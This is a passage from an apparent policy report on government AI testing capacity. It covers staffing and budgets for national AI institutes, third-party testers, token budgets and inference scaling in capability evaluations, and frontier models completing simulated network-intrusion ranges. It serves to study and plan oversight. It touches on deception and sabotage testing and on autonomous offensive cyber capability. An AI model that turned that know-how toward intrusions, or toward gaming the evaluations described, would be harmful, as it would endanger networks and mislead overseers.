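The actual releases of 2026 suggest this is not far off. Between February and November, Anthropic released at least five major models (Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2), counting each Mythos model and its Fable twin as one. OpenAI released at least four (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra). Nine models in eleven months is about ten a year, or five per company. If each test took 30 days, an average of 0.8 models from these two companies would be in testing at any time.

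If the American centre's other partners, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, matched that pace, the five companies would produce 25 models a year, and testers would have an average load of 2.1 models at a time. Testers also examined at least three Chinese open-weight models in 2026: DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These would bring the average to about 2.3 if each took 30 days. The average could be lower, because Microsoft or xAI may well release fewer major models than Anthropic does. It could also be higher, because the count leaves out smaller models and updates.

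IFP's equipped version of the centre would spend 16% of its budget on running tests and monitoring progress. If the 33-person centre spent the same share of a $15 million budget, it could pay for seven people to do this work, or about three per model. Those three would have a month to cover cyber, biology, chemistry, AI research, behaviour and safeguards, and IFP expects the same group to follow foreign AI projects as well. With a $10 million budget, the centre could pay for fewer than five people to do all of this.

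The average also understates the workload in the busiest weeks, because releases cluster. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September. If a tester had received each model 30 days before its release, the two testing periods would have overlapped for 28 days. In the worked example in the section on priorities, reviewers spent 18 days of a 30-day window on one model. Two such models would need 36 days of review, so the same staff would have to drop half the long tasks or finish after both releases.

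If releases fell at random through the year, with an average of 2.5 models in testing, the standard formula for random arrivals (the Poisson distribution) gives these odds:

| Models the tester can handle at once | Share of the time with more models than that |
|---|---|
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 4% |

So to be overloaded less than 5% of the time, a programme needs capacity for five models, twice the average. Some of that capacity would sit idle for much of the year, which would be hard to defend in a budget hearing, though staff could use quiet weeks to build new tests. The table probably understates the risk of overload, because developers have reasons to answer a rival's launch with their own, so releases are likely to cluster more than random ones would.

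The number of models in testing at once depends on how long each test takes. With 30 models a year and ten-day tests, an average of 0.8 models would be in testing at any time. If a tester ran a 58-day laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues on every model, nearly five trials would be under way at any time, each with its own laboratory and volunteers. This is another reason to run one large trial a year and use quick tests in between.

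### Why more money doesn't quickly become more testers

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. IFP says the centre would have to pay at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal scale. It would need special hiring authorities, which NIST has, to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the scale allows. Frontier laboratories can still offer far more. Roll Call reports that Obernolte's bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too.

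Security clearances further shrink the pool of candidates. Staff need them for the centre's classified work, but clearances can take months, and foreign citizens rarely qualify for American ones. This matters because the field's specialists come from many countries. AISI's director, Beaumont, describes its experts as "drawn from around the world". Many specialists live in San Francisco, where AISI has also set up an office, announced in 2024.

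Testers compete for staff mainly with the AI laboratories, which are also the best place to recruit. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. Such hires bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they can also raise doubts about where their loyalties lie. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the centre. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Other laboratory staff may now think that joining the centre would put their careers at risk.

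Small teams also suffer more from each departure. ABC News reports that staff have left the centre, and Reuters described a plan in October to move three senior officials to the White House. Three people are 9% of a team of 33, but these officials are likely to be a much larger share of those who know how to plan a test and judge its results.

IFP suggests several ways to get money and staff without waiting for Congress. NIST could shift money from its $1.1 billion research account, about 70% of which is flexible. The Commerce Department could draw on a fund for one-off expenses. Other agencies could lend staff or pay the centre for evaluations. Borrowing staff is probably the fastest option, since they already work for the government and some will have clearances. But IFP considers staff loans and paid evaluations insufficient even for its limited version of the centre, and the lending agency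 can call a borrowed expert back in the middle of a test.

### What third-party testers can take on

Outside organisations already do much specialised testing. Irregular tests models' cyber ability, SecureBio tests them on biology, Apollo Research looks for deception, and METR focuses on AI research and autonomy. Gray Swan worked with AISI on attacks against AI agents, and those attacks revealed 62,000 vulnerabilities, according to Beaumont. A government that used all of these organisations would get expertise it could not hire in a month.

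Outside groups are narrow in scope, though, and a developer may give them very little time, such as the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. They are also busy in the same weeks as governments because they test the same models, so they add less capacity during a rush than you might expect from their number. They can't use classified information unless a government clears their staff.

The EU's Code of Practice and the September accord on independent auditors are about to increase demand for them. A draft bill in Congress from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require frontier companies to use auditors licensed by the American centre, but the companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. According to Transformer, the draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress, though a later one could revive parts of it.

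All these schemes would draw on the same small group of specialists. If auditors hired them from AISI or the American centre, the total amount of testing might hardly change. A shortage of testers would also weaken the EU's rule, since the Code excuses developers who can't find a qualified one.

Security companies that test models need customers, and the developers of those models are among the most likely ones. If a developer chooses and pays its tester, the tester has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

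Testers who work for free still depend on developers for access to models. METR could do its unpaid work on Mythos 5.2 only because Anthropic agreed to it. A non-profit that lost access to the leading models would have little left to test. Government institutes without a legal right to access models are in much the same position, even though taxpayers fund them.

The conflict of interest is real, but there is little public evidence that it has distorted results. Apollo, for instance, played down its own reassuring findings on Astra, which a tester keen to please OpenAI would have had little reason to do. The greater danger may be that developers don't commission some tests at all. A developer can get an honest report on cyber ability without asking anyone to test for sabotage.

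Governments could reduce the problem by choosing the tester themselves and paying from a common fund to which all large developers contribute. The developer would then have no say in who gets the next contract. Some current proposals would instead bring company money closer to the government tester. For example, IFP backs the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation for industry and philanthropists to support NIST's work, including the centre's. Appropriations would still pay for core work, but a foundation that took money from frontier developers would need strict rules to keep donors out of decisions about tests.

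OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Its motive may be harmless, since a company that must answer to testers in several countries may well prefer one competent national tester to several weak ones. But public funds would be a safer source of that money than the companies.

### What institutes can share

Countries can also save effort by sharing work. The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI helped to launch in 2024 under an earlier name. In a joint exercise in 2025, members worked on methods for testing whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cyber threats. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice. It lets institutes compare methods and agree on standards, but it can't take over testing when its members are busy.

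AISI also has two-way arrangements. Its 2024 agreement with the American institute covered shared research and model access, and transfers of expert staff. In 2026 AISI made agreements with Australia's new institute and with Germany. Partnerships with developers, including Microsoft and Google DeepMind, add research capacity, but the developers can't provide independent judgement of their own models.

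The most widely shared tool is Inspect, AISI's software for running tests, which it published in April 2024. Whoever writes a test supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a marking method. Inspect then sends the prompts, manages the tools and long exchanges, and can have another AI model mark the answers. Another institute can then run the same test on a new model with little extra programming.

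AISI has since published dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents from other systems, and Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts. In June 2026 it released parts of the engineering set-up for its own evaluations. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics use these tools. They could save a small institute a lot of money, because building tests and standards makes up almost half the cost of IFP's four workstreams.

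But institutes can't share everything this way. If they publish the tasks and answers for a dangerous-capability test, these may end up in developers' training data, and later models may score well from memory. Biology tests can contain information that would help an attacker. Some of the most valuable tests use secrets about weapons or government networks, which countries share with few allies, if any. So each institute still has to write many of its hardest tests itself, even though the software can be given away.

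AISI and CAISSI could also divide the models between them. With an average load of 2.5 models, each would have 1.25 in testing at a time. They would lose the second opinion, which is useful because different teams bring out different abilities in the same model. Dividing the work by subject instead would make it easier to miss dangers that combine two fields. It would also require both institutes to have access to each model. One government can quickly upset such a plan, as the White House's request in September to keep new models from AISI showed.

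Nor can a second team make up for poor access, as the two institutes' curtailed joint test of Kimi K3 showed.

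## How much computing does a test need to show what a model can do?

An agent that is stuck on a task can keep trying for as long as someone pays for its tokens, so testers have to decide when to stop it. Until late 2025, the limit they chose rarely changed the result much, because many models lost track of their work early and extra tokens helped little. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Testers who keep the old limits can now get a reassuringly low score only because they stopped the model too soon.

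### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's score against its token budget. To draw one, testers run every task with a large budget and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget *t* is then:

S(*t*) = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all attempts

Suppose a model attempts a task four times, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. Three attempts succeed, after 1 million, 6 million and 30 million tokens, and the fourth runs out. The model's score is 25% at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. The fourth attempt might have succeeded with 80 million, so 75% is a lower bound on the score at larger budgets. If the score on a whole test suite is still rising with the budget when the test stops, some of the failed attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens.

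A score that stops rising with more compute is better evidence of a limit, but only for the set-up tested. The level at which it flattens also matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview levelled off on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. Sonnet seems to have been unable to do the harder steps, while Mythos had few steps left to complete.

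### Cyber tests at 50 million tokens

For the March study, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can take in that much text at once, so AISI's test software replaced older parts of the record with a summary, a method called compaction. Irregular did something similar.

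About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds a little over 5 points. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

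The samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. AISI and Irregular also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them, though the newer models gained more than the older ones with the same type of software.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect using 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's short cyber tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours, or almost two working days, with 50 million. The token budget also changes how fast time horizons seem to double from one model to the next.

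### Other subjects, and the HealthBench exception

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether the pattern holds outside cyber. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five public benchmarks with the same software throughout. They also reused AISI's results on two cyber benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

Each model made ten attempts at every task on the five benchmarks. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software ended an attempt if the model kept giving essentially the same answer. In five of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

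| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
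| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are measured from the top of the usual range, so they don't mean that software tasks need few tokens. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that gain came within budgets that some testers already use.

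On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A model that gives medical advice can't test it on a patient. McFadyen and colleagues say the flat curve could also come from the marking or from software that doesn't suit the task.

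The studies also agree that newer models usually benefit more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Using fewer tokens per task contributed less, and less consistently. So a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small to show what this year's can do, and comparing the two at a small budget will understate progress. But AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

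### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. A long attempt lets the model build on what it has learned and fix its mistakes, while short attempts give it ten fresh starts. If a task takes 8 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail, however able the model is. If success depends on having the right idea at the start, ten short attempts are better than one long one.

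McFadyen and colleagues compared long attempts with repeated short ones at the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 42% with one attempt and 61% when one success in ten attempts was enough. On HealthBench, the chance of at least one answer above the study's median score rose from 50% to 78%. Success rates on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro rose by less than 3 percentage points each, and short attempts matched long ones on SWE-Bench Pro only when the total budget exceeded 20 million tokens.

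Extra computing can help on HealthBench, but only if somebody can pick out the good answer. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack worked, so one success in ten attempts is useful, but a beginner with ten laboratory protocols can't easily tell which one is sound. Pass@N, which needs only one success, is therefore a fair measure for cyber but overstates what a model can help a beginner do in most biology.

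Repeating short runs is also becoming a worse substitute for long ones. On all five benchmarks, splitting the budget into short runs helped newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Time limits can cut off an agent in the same way. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks when given two hours per task and 47 when given sixteen. In one case, the model worked out the attack within two hours but had no time left to program it. The extra hours let it finish the work rather than giving it new skill, but a defender would care about the finished attack either way.

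### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it. The data covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed ≈ *c* × (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here *c* is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *b* is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if *b* is 0.7. Either way, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are usually the most important for judging danger.

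AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is steeper than the fitted law. A working week has 2,400 minutes, so even with an exponent of 1.0, a week-long task needs only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The rule can match the law only if "thousands" means several hundred thousand.

Comparing the law with the estimated time horizons suggests that models also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon only sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, an exponent of 1.0 would let models take on tasks twenty times longer, and a lower exponent would allow even longer ones. The comparison is rough, because the law uses the success that took the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires 80% reliability.

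The time a person needs for a single task is a poor guide to how much computing to allow an agent for it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest link between human ratings of difficulty and the tokens agents used on coding tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Even with that much variation, computing needs could still rise with human time across tasks that range from minutes to days. That trend can help a tester plan the computing for a whole suite, but using it to cap each task separately would cut off many attempts too early.

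### A cost example

The cost of a test is the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model's standard price per million tokens is $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input, which is text that OpenAI's servers have recently processed and stored. Storing text for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens.

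The cache matters a great deal for agents, because the software resends the whole record to the model at every step. Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that 95% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 4% are new input that goes into the cache, and 1% are output. A million tokens then costs about $1.18 ($0.38 for cached input, $0.40 for new input, and $0.40 for output).

| 100 tasks, 10 attempts each | Small budget | Large budget |
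|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Total tokens | 2.5 billion | 50 billion |
| Cost per attempt | $2.95 | $59 |
| Total cost | $2,950 | $59,000 |

These totals assume that every attempt uses its whole budget, but many end early because the model succeeds or stops trying. In the March study, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt with the 50-million limit, and always less than $60. Running the newest models on the hardest tests costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

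Technical details can change the cost of a test as much as the budget does. Without the cache, the large test would cost about $416,000. The input price doubles for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, which is another reason to use compaction. McFadyen and colleagues compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

Even a small institute could afford $59,000 to test one model in one area, such as cyber. But five developers could plausibly release 25 models a year, and testing them all in that area would cost almost $1.5 million. That is more than the roughly $1 million CAISSI could spend on all its computing out of a $15 million budget. A developer could waive the charge, but the tester would then depend on the developer's generosity for the size of the test as well as for access.

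Testers can cut the cost by saving the large budget for tasks the model never solves with the small one. Suppose they run all 100 tasks at the small budget and the model solves 70 of them at least once. Running only the other 30 at the large budget costs $17,700, which brings the whole test to about $20,650, roughly a third of the full price. The testers lose some information about how reliably the model would solve the 70 easier tasks with more tokens, but they still learn which of the 100 tasks it can solve.

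### How many attempts are enough?

One success proves that a model can do a task. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds occasionally may happen to fail every time during the test. If the true success rate is *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

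| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Cost at 2.5 million tokens each | Cost at 50 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $15 | $295 |
| 10 | 26% | $30 | $590 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $89 | $1,770 |
| 59 | 5% | $174 | $3,480 |
| 299 | 1% | $882 | $17,640 |

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time could therefore fail ten times in a row, and no defender would consider that success rate safe. The upper limit on the success rate also applies only at the token budget tested. If a task takes 8 million tokens of work, even 299 failures at 2.5 million tokens are no evidence of how the model would do with 50 million. For a long task, a tester with $600 would probably learn more from ten long attempts than from 200 short ones.

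Small numbers of attempts also make models hard to compare. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the earlier version in three. If both versions had the same ability, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37% of the time. Averages over a suite are much steadier, because 100 tasks with five attempts each give 500 results, but they can hide the result on the task that matters most.

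### Stopping early without missing much

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, AISI's open-source tool for avoiding attempts that add little information. After each batch of results, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the model's true score with a set probability (97% by default). It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once the interval is narrow enough, which in the main trial meant less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop earlier if the interval is no longer shrinking, because more data would hardly help.

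A dangerous ability may show up only once in hundreds of attempts, so rare successes need more precise estimates. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than 1 percentage point instead of 5. If a model fails every attempt, it takes 69 attempts to bring the upper limit on its success rate below 5% at 97% confidence, and 349 to bring it below 1%.

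Pilditch tried the tool on sets of about 200 questions or writing tasks with ten repetitions each. The tool ran in "shadow mode", where it recorded when it would have stopped the test but let the test finish, so the two results could be compared. Across the nine settings, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials, and the largest change in a score was 2.2 points.

This evidence doesn't transfer easily to dangerous-capability tests. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were old by then, and none of the tasks was a long agent run. The lowest success rate was about 5%, too high to trigger the protection for rare successes in the main trial. Pilditch tested that protection separately. In one simulation of pass-or-fail scoring, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A test with five attempts per task also has far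 fewer repetitions to cut. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that leaner tests may save less, but that even a few long runs are worth saving.

Optstop determines how many attempts to make. AISI is working separately on "minimum informative budgets" for the length of each attempt. Testers would raise the budget until further increases no longer let the model complete harder tasks, then treat that budget as the minimum for a meaningful result.

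It is hard to decide when a curve has stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if the score rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points between half the budget and the full budget. AISI's set of 71 cyber tasks with five attempts each gives 355 results, so each extra success adds 0.28 points. A curve with one extra success in the second half of the budget would therefore count as flat, while two would make it count as rising. The scores of all ten models tested on that set were still rising at 50 million tokens. A minimum budget based on one model may also be too small for the next, so testers would have to check it again for each new model.

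Testers can use less computing by forecasting the results of long runs from short ones. If the score rises by about 5 points with each doubling of the token budget up to 10 million, a tester can extend that trend to 50 million. This could work for a suite with many tasks of different lengths, where each increase in budget lets the model complete a few more. It would fail badly on a single long task. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a forecast based on complete successes in shorter runs would have been zero.

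Two related methods apply to individual runs. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts an agent's total token use while it works. On 288 replayed runs of GPT-5.4 on programming tasks, it used 21% fewer tokens than fixed budgets did and let just as many runs finish. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) treats a run that stopped early as incomplete data instead of a failure, and estimates an upper bound on the steps the agent would need to succeed. Both methods would help a tester divide up a limited budget, but they don't show what a model could do with twenty times as much computing.

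### Would an attacker spend that much?

One objection to very large test budgets is that few attackers could afford to spend as much. A test that gave a model $1 million of computing for every task would reveal little about what ordinary criminals could do with it.

At present prices, the objection is weak for budgets of 50 million tokens. An attempt costs about $59 in the example above, while the 14 hours of expert work it can replace would cost $1,400 at $100 an hour. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that an agent may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job, or because it is using more computing relative to what a person would cost for the same job. In the first case, a large bill can still be lower than what a person would charge. Even a task that needs 2 billion tokens would cost about $2,400 at the example's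 price.

The objection is stronger when success is rare. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $59 an attempt and a 2% success rate, each success costs $2,950 on average. Cost per success is usually high at small token budgets because almost every attempt fails. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget at which cost per success is lowest.

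That low point can mislead if testers calculate it for a mixed set of tasks. In AISI's example of 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a success costs at most about $47 with the small budget and $197 with the large one. But the successes with the small budget are likely to be mostly easy tasks, and an attacker who needs a hard task done can't get it at the lower price.

More computing doesn't always produce better results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with the budget, though unevenly across models. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. An attacker with a strong model may outperform a better-funded one with a weak model.

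The price of a given level of ability is falling, though the best model doesn't always get cheaper. On OpenAI's price list, GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, compared with $14 for the older GPT-5.3. When a model's price halves, an attacker can buy twice as many tokens with the same money, which in AISI's example adds another 5 points. An attack that only a government could afford when a model comes out may be affordable for a criminal group a year or two later.

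So testers should publish a curve of results across budgets, rather than pick one attacker and one budget. Marking a few spending levels on the curve, such as $5, $50 and $5,000 per attempt, would let officials see what a hobbyist, a criminal group and a state could each get from the model. The high end costs the tester more than the attacker, because the attacker needs only one success against one target, while the tester has to pay for repeated runs of every task.

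## How long does a new test stay hard enough to be useful?

No matter how much computing power testers allow, a test stops being informative once every strong model passes it. In 2026, models solved three of AISI's cyber ranges. They solved the newest of the three the first time AISI used it.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, first by asking them questions in a chat and then with capture-the-flag challenges. By early 2025 it was moving on from public challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described these as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring on real networks. AISI wanted its own cyber ranges, with a mix of operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software.

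The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from the first look around to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview did not solve Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

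That gap closed within about a month. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, and by late July even an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had done so once.

AISI had warned in its April report that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

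Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range and that the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. The builders worked out how an attacker might approach the network and defended it accordingly. They left no deliberate way in, so nobody could be sure beforehand that the range could be solved.

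| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Both Astra models went beyond known techniques, testing their own hypotheses and building or repairing tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X.

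AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests on a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The GPT-6 Astra tests are harder to date. AISI used that model in the supply-chain simulations before its release on 3 September, but says it built its harder ranges after The Last Ones was beaten in April. A five-month project that began then would have ended in mid-September, and most of AISI's cyber testing was on hold until about 1 October. The GPT-6 Astra tests therefore probably took place in October or November, too late to inform that model's launch.

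### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. The range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. This is a large omission, because even the faster model's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and a real security team would have had that long to notice something. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

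A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. In effect, they started as attackers who already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can move through a well-defended network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

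The range still can't measure whether future models improve from the same starting point, because a later model can't beat 12 successes in 12 runs. But the result was valuable when it appeared. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, the NCSC called it a "major step change" and said it changed the risk calculation for all organisations.

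### How fast the target moves

AISI tracks progress on its shorter cyber tasks with 80% time horizons. The best models' horizon, measured with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate was eight months, which it revised in February 2026, according to TokenFeed.

Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so progress looks faster when testers allow more tokens. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If 60% steeper means 1.6 times as many doublings per month, the doubling time falls from 4.7 months to about 2.9. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% figure. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 6-fold at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one.

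These rates may not apply directly to a range, because a range isn't a short task. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so nobody can place the two on the same scale. Designers can still use the rates for planning.

### How hard must a new test be?

Suppose a test takes *B* months to build, should stay useful for *L* months after that, and horizons double every *T* months. If progress is steady, the test must be harder than one that challenges today's best models by a factor of:

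2^((*B* + *L*)/*T*)

The table gives the factor for a test that takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did.

| Useful life after completion | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| None (just current when finished) | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 5.1 | 13 |
| 12 months | 12 | 55 |
| 3 years | 420 | 16,000 |

How long a test stays useful depends as much on the starting horizon as on the growth rate. Suppose a designer wants a test to last six months and starts from the 2-hour horizon that AISI measured with the small token budget. The designer would multiply 2 hours by 5.1 and write tasks of about 10 hours. But with the large budget, the horizon was already about 14 hours, so the test would be too easy from the start.

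With a starting point of 14 hours and the faster rate, the designer would need tasks of about 190 hours, or almost five working weeks. Even those would be too short to challenge the models, which by definition usually complete tasks at the 80% horizon. Long tasks are also expensive to check. At $100 an hour, having one expert work through a 190-hour task would cost $19,000.

Rearranging the formula gives the useful life of a test that is *k* times as hard as one that challenges today's models:

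*L* = *T* × log₂(*k*) − *B*

So a test ten times as hard would last about eleven months after completion at the slower rate and about five months at the faster one. Doubling the difficulty adds only *T* months to the test's life, and each month cut from construction adds one month. At the faster rate, cutting construction from five months to two adds about as much time as doubling the difficulty, and is probably easier.

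All of this assumes steady growth, but progress in 2026 has not been steady. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. If one new model brings a fourfold jump on top of the trend, that equals two doublings, or about nine months of a test's planned life at the slower rate and six at the faster. A test meant to last six months would then be out of date by the time it was finished.

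A jump of this kind seems to have happened on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved the range, and the next model tested solved it every time. If testers look only at whether a model completes the range, they learn that something changed between the two models but not how fast, and they get no warning as models get close to completing it.

A test can also be too hard to be useful, which limits how high designers can aim. If every model scores zero, testers can't tell a model that nearly succeeded from one that got nowhere, or a hard task from a broken one. Partial credit helps. On The Last Ones, AISI saw the average number of completed steps rise for months before any model finished. Counting steps is harder on a range with no planned route, because the designers don't know the steps in advance.

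### Can a test last for years?

IFP was more optimistic when it drew up a budget for the American centre. It assumed that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates" and that their builders can move to other work.

Recent cyber tests don't support this. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures. The British and American institutes relied on ExploitBench, a set of browser flaws, to test Kimi K3 in July.

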